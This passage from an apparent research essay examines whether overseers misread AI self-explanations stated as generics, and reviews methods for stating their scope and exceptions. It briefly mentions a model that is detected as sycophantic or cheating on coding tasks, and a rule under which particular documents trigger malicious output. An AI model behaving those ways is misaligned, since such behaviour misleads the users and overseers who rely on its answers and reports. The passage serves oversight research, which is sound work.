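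If models read other models' explanations in the same way, a model overseer would expect "I decline such requests" to apply to more cases than a human overseer would. Changing "I decline" to "I declined" would also correct this broad reading less in a model than in a person, so it might not be enough.

This conclusion calls for caution, because it is unclear whether respondents rated how broad a claim the sentence makes or how broadly they believed the finding applies. The models also rated generics as more credible than laypeople did, by 1.05 points for ChatGPT-5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek, so their breadth ratings may have been higher partly because they believed the findings more. They may sometimes have been right. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing related research, but such research would not be available for another model's habits.

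The study also had no correct ratings to compare the responses with, so it measured how readers differed, not whether they were wrong. It didn't include quantified statements or stated exceptions, which a test for systematic misreading would need.

Knowledge of the subject may protect readers from misreading the scope of generics better than general education does. Psychologists and biomedical researchers gave lower ratings than laypeople, but experts from other fields did not differ significantly from laypeople when they read generics, though those groups had only about 20 people each. Experience testing language models may protect an overseer better than a doctorate in an unrelated field such as chemistry.

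An overseer model might also pass generics on to people. When the researchers asked how best to report a statistically significant finding with a medium effect, ChatGPT-5 chose the generic 52 percent of the time, compared with 6 percent of the people who made a choice. Its stated reason was that hedging with "might" could "dilute the message". DeepSeek chose the generic 4 percent of the time, even though it interpreted generics more broadly than any other group. A developer would therefore need to check separately how an overseer model interprets generics and how often it writes them.

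### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared how well readers predict a model's behavior from generic and quantified wordings of the same self-explanation. Such an experiment would need general statements from models whose behavior is known.

A study of whether overseers misread generics could use the measurements of model behavior that Blandfort and Pawar have released. Researchers could ask the same models to describe themselves, keep the generics that the measurements support, and vary only the wording. They should choose behaviors that differ from model to model, so that readers can't guess the answers from what they know about AI in general. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation in academic test scores is specific to the model, compared with about 97 percent in tests of whether agents follow policies.

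Suppose that a model keeps a correct answer in 80 percent of the conversations where a user objects. It does so 95 percent of the time in most subjects but only 20 percent of the time on legal questions, which make up a fifth of the total. Researchers could randomly assign readers to six groups:

- **No explanation:** readers learn only that users sometimes object to the model's answers.
- **Generic:** "I keep a correct answer when users object."
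- **Generic with a reminder:** the same sentence, followed by "This statement may have exceptions."
- **Quantity:** "I keep a correct answer in about 80 percent of cases when users object."
- **Exception:** "I keep a correct answer when users object, except on most legal questions."
- **Universal:** "I always keep a correct answer when users object." This is false, but it shows what readers expect when a statement allows no exceptions.

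Each reader would estimate in how many of 100 conversations the model keeps its answer, first overall, then separately for legal questions and for other subjects. Unlike Chen and colleagues' annotators, readers should be free to read generic statements as they normally would. They should also give their estimates before explaining them, in case explaining makes them overlook exceptions.

After making their predictions, readers should describe which cases they thought the statement covered, because predictions alone may not reveal this. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), only about half of the participants who predicted an AI system's decisions with at least 80 percent accuracy could name the rule the system used.

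The following invented results show how the experiment could distinguish between explanations of an error. The numbers are average estimates of how often the model keeps its answer, and the true figure is 80.

| No explanation | Generic | Generic with a reminder | Quantity | What the results would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 96 | 84 | 80 | The generic misleads readers, who overlook exceptions until someone reminds them |
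| 70 | 96 | 95 | 80 | The generic misleads readers, who allow for exceptions but think they are rare |
| 96 | 96 | 95 | 80 | Readers expect models to be consistent, whatever the explanation |
| 70 | 80 | 79 | 80 | Readers judge the scope of the generic correctly |

Testing overseers on one statement wouldn't be enough to show whether they misread its scope, because a high estimate of how often the model behaves as described is reasonable if most models that write such a sentence nearly always do. Researchers should therefore include consistent and inconsistent models in roughly the proportions in which they make such statements, and measure the average error. If they sampled only models with many exceptions, even readers who make reasonable estimates would seem careless.

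The uniform models would also help check the reminder. If the reminder improves readers' estimates for inconsistent models but worsens their estimates for uniform ones by the same amount, it has only made readers more doubtful.

The experiment would need only about 98 people in each of the six groups, or just under 600 in total, to detect a 10-point difference between two wordings with the usual 80 percent power. This assumes that individual estimates typically vary by about 25 points. Researchers could run the same test on language models at little cost, giving each statement in a new conversation so that a model can't compare the wordings.

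## Ways to state scope and exceptions

If overseers overlook the exceptions to a generic statement, a natural remedy is to include its limits in the sentence. Readers of "I answer most questions about medication" can expect some refusals. With "I answer questions about medication unless someone asks for a dose", they can also tell when to expect them.

### One explanation in eight wordings

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether her sleeping pills can cause headaches. The assistant answers, and explains, "I answer questions about medication." An overseer then has to predict what it will do with ten new messages. In this invented example, it behaves as follows:

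- It answers six ordinary questions about storage, alcohol, driving, brand names, rashes and how a painkiller works.
- It declines to tell one user how many sleeping pills to take, and another how much cough medicine to give a child.
- It gives a nurse the usual adult dose of an antibiotic.
- It declines to explain how to buy sleeping pills without a prescription.

The assistant therefore answers seven messages and declines three. The table shows how well a reader could predict these responses from each of eight wordings of the explanation, with no other knowledge. A wording covers a message if it supports a definite prediction about that message.

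| Format | Wording | What the reader can predict | Cases covered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | "I answer questions about medication." | An answer, by default | 10 | 7 |
| Quantity | "I answer questions about medication in most cases." | An answer, with some refusals | 10 | 7 |
| Past-tense report | "I answered this question about headaches." | Nothing about new messages | 0 | – |
| Hedge | "I may answer questions about medication." | Nothing definite | 0 | – |
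| Condition | "I answer questions about medication when nobody asks for a dose." | An answer if the message doesn't ask for a dose | 7 | 6 |
| Named exception | "I answer questions about medication unless someone asks for a dose." | A refusal for doses and an answer otherwise | 10 | 8 |
| Measured rate | "I answered 70 of 100 test questions about medication." | About seven answers in ten | 10 | 7 |
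| Changed input | "If you had asked how many pills to take, I would have declined." | A refusal for that question | 1 | 1 |

The generic, the quantity and the measured rate all lead to the same ten predictions, because when most messages get an answer, an answer is the best guess for each one. The quantity and the rate also help readers estimate how many refusals to expect and make predictions in probabilities. A reader who gives each message a 70 percent chance of an answer has an average squared error of 0.21, compared with 0.30 for a reader who is certain of an answer each time.

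The named exception is more useful for individual messages because it covers two of the refusals, but it also leads the reader to wrongly expect a refusal for the nurse. Neither the exception nor the condition helps with the request to buy pills without a prescription, because that isn't a request for a dose.

Read strictly, the condition doesn't cover requests for a dose. But many readers will take "when" to mean "only when" and predict that such requests are refused. They would then make the same ten predictions as readers of the named exception, and get eight right.

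Whether the condition or the exception is better depends on what the reader needs. The condition has a precision of 86 percent (six of seven predictions) but gives no prediction for the other three messages. The exception covers all ten, with a precision of 80 percent. These figures depend on the mix of messages. If nobody had asked for a dose, the exception would have led to the same predictions as the generic.

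### Doubt and scope

"May" can look like a weaker version of "most", but the two words do different work. A hedge expresses doubt about whether a claim is true. A quantity, condition or exception changes which cases the claim covers. A speaker can combine either with the other:

- "I may answer every question about medication" expresses doubt about a claim that allows no exceptions.
- "I certainly answer most questions about medication" expresses confidence in a claim that allows many.

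After testing the assistant on thousands of questions, a developer would know whether the first claim was true, and could drop the "may" if it was or the whole sentence if it wasn't. The developer would still have to keep the "most" in the second claim, because the assistant does refuse some questions.

Hedging is therefore a poor way to correct a reader who takes a generic statement too broadly. Hedges slightly lowered readers' ratings of how broadly research findings apply. But "I may answer questions about medication" gives readers no more reason to expect a refusal about doses than about storage. A reader who takes the hedge seriously becomes less sure of every prediction, including the six that were right. "May" can also express permission, in which case the sentence describes what the developer allows.

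A percentage can express either doubt or scope. "There is a 70 percent chance that I will answer a question about medication" could describe an assistant that always answers seven out of ten kinds of medication question and always declines the rest, or one that answers any given question seven times in ten. Only in the first case could an overseer better predict whether the assistant will answer by finding out which kinds of question it declines.

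### Rules with a known precision and coverage

Researchers were trying to give explanations clear limits before today's language models existed. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) proposed explaining a single decision with an if-then rule called an anchor. Suppose a program classifies the review "This movie is not bad" as positive. The anchor might be "if a review contains 'not' and 'bad', the program classifies it as positive". If both words stay, changing the rest of the review hardly ever changes the result.

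An algorithm finds the rule by testing the program on altered versions of the input. For text, it replaces some of the words with random words of the same part of speech. Two measures then describe each candidate rule:

Precision = share of altered inputs meeting the rule that get the original result

Coverage = share of all altered inputs that meet the rule

The algorithm starts with an empty rule, which covers everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each step it keeps the ten candidates that seem most precise. Among the rules that are precise enough, it returns the one with the highest coverage. With the settings in the paper, "precise enough" means:

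P(precision ≥ 0.95) ≥ 0.95

The two thresholds happen to be equal, but the inner one limits scope, allowing up to 5 percent of the covered inputs to be exceptions. The outer one limits doubt, which remains because the algorithm has tested only a sample. More testing would reduce that doubt but not the number of exceptions.

An anchor, like the condition in the medication example, supports no prediction about cases that don't meet its conditions. In tests on income, re-arrest and loan data, anchors had an average precision of at least 93 percent with every program tested, but the average anchor covered only 1 to 29 percent of the cases, depending on the data and the program.

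Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people respect these limits. They asked 26 students with some training in machine learning to predict what various programs would do with new cases. The students were to predict only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Some of the explanations they were shown were anchors. Others came from LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers, which lists features of the input and gives each a positive or negative weight.

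The table gives approximate results after one explanation, calculated from the published precision and coverage. The remaining answers were "I don't know".

| What the students predicted | No explanation | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program's income predictions | 44% right, 36% wrong | 61% right, 28% wrong | 43% right, 0% wrong |
| A program's re-arrest predictions | 53% right, 11% wrong | 54% right, 1% wrong | 24% right, 1% wrong |
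| Answers about a first image | 24% right, 15% wrong | 41% right, 30% wrong | 30% right, 2% wrong |
| Answers about a second image | 21% right, 10% wrong | 41% right, 13% wrong | 27% right, 0% wrong |

Students who read anchors made almost no wrong predictions, but they also made fewer right ones than students who read LIME explanations. The benefit came mostly from knowing when not to predict. That helps an overseer who can run the uncertain cases through the model, but it is less useful to someone who needs a prediction for every case.

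Students also made predictions faster with anchors on the income task, taking 13 seconds per prediction compared with 28.5 seconds with a LIME explanation. The advantage in precision was less consistent. After students saw a second explanation on the same task, their precision fell to 87 percent with anchors and rose to 90 percent with LIME.

The study compared rules with lists of weights, so it doesn't show that a rule works better than a generic such as "reviews that contain 'not bad' are positive". The students also had an "I don't know" option and instructions to use it, which an overseer reading a model's explanation in ordinary work doesn't have.

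Sometimes no short rule is accurate. The program estimated that one man in the income data had a 57 percent chance of earning more than $50,000, which was close to its dividing line. His anchor needed nine conditions, including his age group, race, education and occupation. Such a rule is precise, but it applies to very few other people.

The guarantee also holds only for inputs altered in the way the researchers chose. A rule that is 95 percent precise for reviews with a few random words replaced could be much less precise for sarcastic reviews.

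### Conditions in ordinary language

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that anchors are still widely used as a baseline for newer methods, but they are hard to apply to a language model's general behavior. A program can check whether a review contains the word "bad" more easily than whether a message "asks for a dose", because people can ask for one in many ways. *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (2025) similarly notes that a rule can require a credit score of at least 600, but that the right kind of condition for text is less clear.

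That paper deals with language models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. It solves the problem by using the presence of particular documents as the conditions. *RUBEN* (2026) does the same, and gives the example of a rule that the model always produces a malicious response if the prompt contains two particular documents. *RUBEN* looks for the smallest set of documents that makes the rule hold. These conditions are easy to check, but they can't express a limit such as "unless someone asks for a dose". *RUBEN* also warns that random variation in the model's output can change the rules from one run to the next.

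Another approach is to write rules in ordinary language and use a language model to check whether they apply. In *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026), a model classifies a report with one rule at a time and abstains if the rule doesn't apply or the case is unclear. When a rule proves too broad, the method uses a second prompt to generate exceptions that would narrow it.

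A developer could narrow "I answer questions about medication" in the same way, by adding an exception after each unexpected refusal. But the rules in that system direct the classification, so a new exception changes what the system does, whereas an exception added to a self-explanation changes only the description. The developer still has to check whether the new description is true.

### Whether models know where their answers change

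A model could also describe its limits by saying how it would have responded to a changed input, as in "If the patient's blood pressure had been 110, I would have predicted low risk." Readers can easily test this by giving the model the changed input in a new conversation.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) ran this test on seven models, all since replaced by newer ones. The models predicted incomes, house prices and heart disease from two to four features. The researchers first collected each model's prediction for every possible combination of feature values, between 1,600 and 1,936 per task, so they knew the smallest change that would flip each prediction.

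They then asked the models to change each input so that the prediction would flip. Most of the changes worked but were far larger than necessary. Those made by OpenAI's o3 always worked, but they exceeded the smallest sufficient change by an average of 16 percent of the data's full range for incomes, 42 percent for house prices and 50 percent for heart disease. When asked for a house it would price above $1.5 million, o3 chose 46 percent of the time the largest one available, which had five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet.

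"I would have priced the largest possible house above $1.5 million" is true, but an overseer can infer almost nothing from it about a house with three bedrooms. A changed input like this gives one point beyond the limit at which the model's answer changes. It locates that limit only if the change is close to the smallest that would change the answer.

When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little. On the income task, the average share of changes that flipped the prediction fell from 97 to 36 percent. Across all models and tasks, the models found the exact smallest change 15 percent of the time, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. Changes that are too small are worse for an overseer than oversized ones, because they make the explanation false while it still sounds informative.

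Random variation explains little of this. When the researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, 91 percent of its failed changes failed with every wording. More likely, the models weren't trying to predict their own answers. In 30 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the researchers found no explicit attempt to work out how it would respond to the changed input. The model often wrote as if some other system would make the prediction. Telling it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 percent.

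Larger models may be better at finding edits to a text that change their own answers. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten older Llama and Qwen models on judging movie reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Each model had to flip its own answer by making a minimal edit to the text. The share of edits that worked rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

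The edits generally stayed close to the original text, but the researchers couldn't check whether a smaller edit would have worked, because nobody can list every possible movie review. Their results show that larger models are better at making edits that change the classification, but not whether those models can identify the point at which it changes.

Kalyvas and colleagues also asked the models to name the key reasons for an answer before editing the text. The edits became smaller and matched more of the words that human annotators had marked as important, but they changed the answer less often. Asking for more careful limits can therefore produce limits that look better but are less accurate, much as instructions to avoid inaccuracies led models to write broader summaries.

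### Finding the limits by experiment

Karvonen and colleagues instead found the limits by testing models from outside. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. An investigator model, usually Claude Opus, looks for unexpected behavior, then tests possible causes by editing the prompt and measuring how often the behavior still occurs. An investigation usually includes 5 to 15 edits, and another model judges whether the results support the proposed explanation.

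Each investigation can produce a report with the behavior's measured rate, the causes that the experiments support, the causes they rule out and a short summary. In the case where Gemma 3 27B misread a function with parameters called "max" and "min", the report gives error rates for several pairs of names:

| Parameter names | How often the model made the mistake |
|---|---|
| "max" and "min" | 87% |
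| "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| "a" and "b" | 3% |

A named exception, such as "I misread the range unless the names are neutral", would hide the gradual fall in the measured error rate because it divides the names into two groups. The report also rules out the surrounding code as a cause, because the model made the mistake 93 percent of the time without that code. An overseer can use that result to predict mistakes in other programs that contain the same function.

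#### Specific questions and open explanations

The researchers used these investigations to train two Qwen models in two ways. In the first, the models learned to answer yes-or-no questions about whether a specific edit would change their behavior. The answer was "yes" if the edit had changed the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points and "no" if the change was at most 15. In the second, the models learned to write the full report explaining the behavior.

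Training on yes-or-no questions carried over to a new kind of test. In the test, a user asked for a moral judgment and gave their own opinion, and the model had to predict whether its answer would change without that opinion. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model always answered "yes". Afterwards, it answered "yes" in 82 percent of the cases where removing the opinion changed its answer and 9 percent of those where it didn't.

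Training raised the larger model's rate of "yes" answers from zero to 11 percent in cases where the opinion mattered, and left it at zero in the others. The model, which has 397 billion parameters, still denied most of the real effects. On new investigations, both models predicted the effects of edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the conversation.

Training on open explanations gave weaker results. When asked why it had given an answer, the larger model was right 68 percent of the time about whether a hint or opinion was responsible, up from 59 percent. The smaller model didn't improve.

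Karvonen and colleagues also gave the explanations to five other models and asked them to predict the effects of edits. Explanations from the untrained models made no difference. Those from the trained models helped the weakest predictors but made the strongest ones less accurate. The trained models wrote confident, specific claims about what would change their behavior, and many were wrong. A strong predictor could already judge the case well from the conversation, so relying on these claims was more likely to make it less accurate.

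The comparison doesn't isolate the format of the answer, because the yes-or-no labels came directly from experiments, whereas the explanations were an investigator's interpretation of those experiments. (Claude Opus investigated the smaller model, and the larger one investigated itself.) Many of these explanations were probably incomplete or partly wrong, and even a correct explanation can fail to cover the particular edit that a predictor has to judge. Still, the detailed format did not solve the problem. Training on the full report was not consistently better or worse than training on a short paragraph.

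These results favor asking a direct question, such as "Would you have declined if I had asked for a dose?", when an overseer already suspects an exception. An open explanation could reveal an exception that nobody had thought to ask about, but models do not yet do this reliably.

#### Stated probabilities

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) describes training Qwen3.6-27B to act as an "observer", a separate role in which the model answers questions about what it does as an assistant. In part of the training, the observer stated how likely a behavior would be after an edit to the prompt, and it earned more reward the closer this probability was to the measured rate.

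The researchers then tested how well the observer could detect behaviors such as sycophancy and cheating on coding tasks. Its score was how often it gave a higher probability to a case with the behavior than to one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The observer scored 0.823 when it reasoned first and then stated a percentage. When the researchers skipped the reasoning and read its internal probabilities for each answer, the score rose to 0.907.

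They suspect that most of the difference comes from putting the probability into words, because a stated figure is coarser than the internal one. If so, a self-explanation with a percentage in it can leave out information the model has. However, the scores only measure whether the observer ranks cases correctly, not whether a behavior the observer puts at 20 percent occurs 20 percent of the time.

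Two larger outside models trained on the same data scored only 0.684 and 0.647, which suggests that the observer had information they lacked. Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage, but they tested something different. Their models had to predict the effect of an edit, while most of the observer's tests concerned what the assistant had already done. Neither result shows that a model can write an accurate list of its own exceptions, and the observer study didn't score free-form answers.

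#### General descriptions

*Self-CTRL* (2026) studies statements closer to the habitual ones that overseers read. It asks a model to describe how it handles a class of requests, such as those involving discrimination, and compares the description with what the model does when given such a request. The training aims to make the two agree with high probability. It would encourage the model to state exceptions accurately only if the test requests include exceptional cases. If nearly all are typical, "I decline such requests" will match the behavior almost every time.

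Limits can also go out of date when training changes the model, as happened in Blandfort and Pawar's experiment. However, *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that after training on explanations of their original behavior, models gave explanations that followed their new behavior.

### What the extra words cost

The report on the misread function uses several hundred words to describe one mistake in one short piece of code. An overseer who reads thousands of explanations can't use that much detail for each. A CHIVE investigation costs about one to two dollars with Claude Opus and less than a tenth of that with a cheaper model, so the reader's time may cost more than the experiments.

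Shorter limits can also mislead, because naming one exception can suggest that there are no others. Someone who reads "I answer questions about medication unless someone asks for a dose" may become more confident that the assistant will explain how to buy pills without a prescription than someone who reads only "I answer questions about medication". A model that doesn't know all its exceptions could add "and there may be others", but like any hedge, this doesn't tell the reader which requests might be exceptions.

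People also leave limits out of the rules they state. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people learned to sort objects by a hidden rule. The rules they wrote down were generally much less specific than the ones they seemed to apply.

A guess stated as a number can look like a measurement. If an assistant answered 70 of 100 randomly chosen test questions, the true rate for questions of that kind is probably between about 60 and 80 percent. If it writes "about 70 percent" without any test, the number has no such support, and readers can't tell. Training on measured reports could make this worse, because a model that has learned to write "87 percent of the time" may do so for a new behavior that nobody has measured. It is safer for the developer to add the figure from test records, along with the number and type of questions.

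An accurate limit does not help a reader who ignores or forgets it. People tend to remember "most" statements as generics, so they may forget a stated quantity before they make a later prediction. The students who read anchors did stay within the anchors' limits, but they made their predictions soon after reading them.

Some limits are also unsafe to publish. If users learn that the assistant declines to give doses unless the user is a nurse, some will claim to be nurses. A developer could give the exception to auditors and leave it out of the explanation users see.

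### When a plain generic is enough

Generics are short, and readers don't have to take them literally. In the medication example, suppose the overseer knows that assistants are often cautious about doses and about buying drugs illegally. This overseer would read "I answer questions about medication" and still predict refusals for all three dose requests and for the request to buy pills without a prescription. Only the prediction about the nurse would be wrong, leaving nine correct predictions, one more than a reader with no background knowledge gets from the named exception.

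This defense depends on readers' background knowledge, so it works well for exceptions that most assistants share and badly for those peculiar to one model. For instance, a model that declines questions about storing insulin would surprise even an experienced overseer. Exceptions of this kind are the most worth stating, but Blandfort and Pawar's results suggest that they are also the ones a model is least likely to know about.

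Ordinary explanations do seem to work for ordinary cases. In their 2026 study, Mayne and colleagues found that predictors were more accurate when they read models' explanations written for users, and also when they read the models' reasoning instead. Karvonen and colleagues found no benefit from untrained models' explanations. They suggest the results differ because they studied unusual behavior and mistakes in open-ended conversations, while Mayne and colleagues studied decisions about short profiles.

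A stated exception is also more useful to someone who will apply the statement many times. Suppose 2 percent of questions about medication ask for a dose, and the assistant declines those and answers the rest. Someone predicting its response to a single random question gains little from knowing the exception, because a prediction based on the generic alone is right 98 percent of the time. An auditor making the same prediction for 10,000 random conversations about medication would avoid about 200 errors by knowing the exception, and far more if a filter had selected the conversations because they ask for doses.
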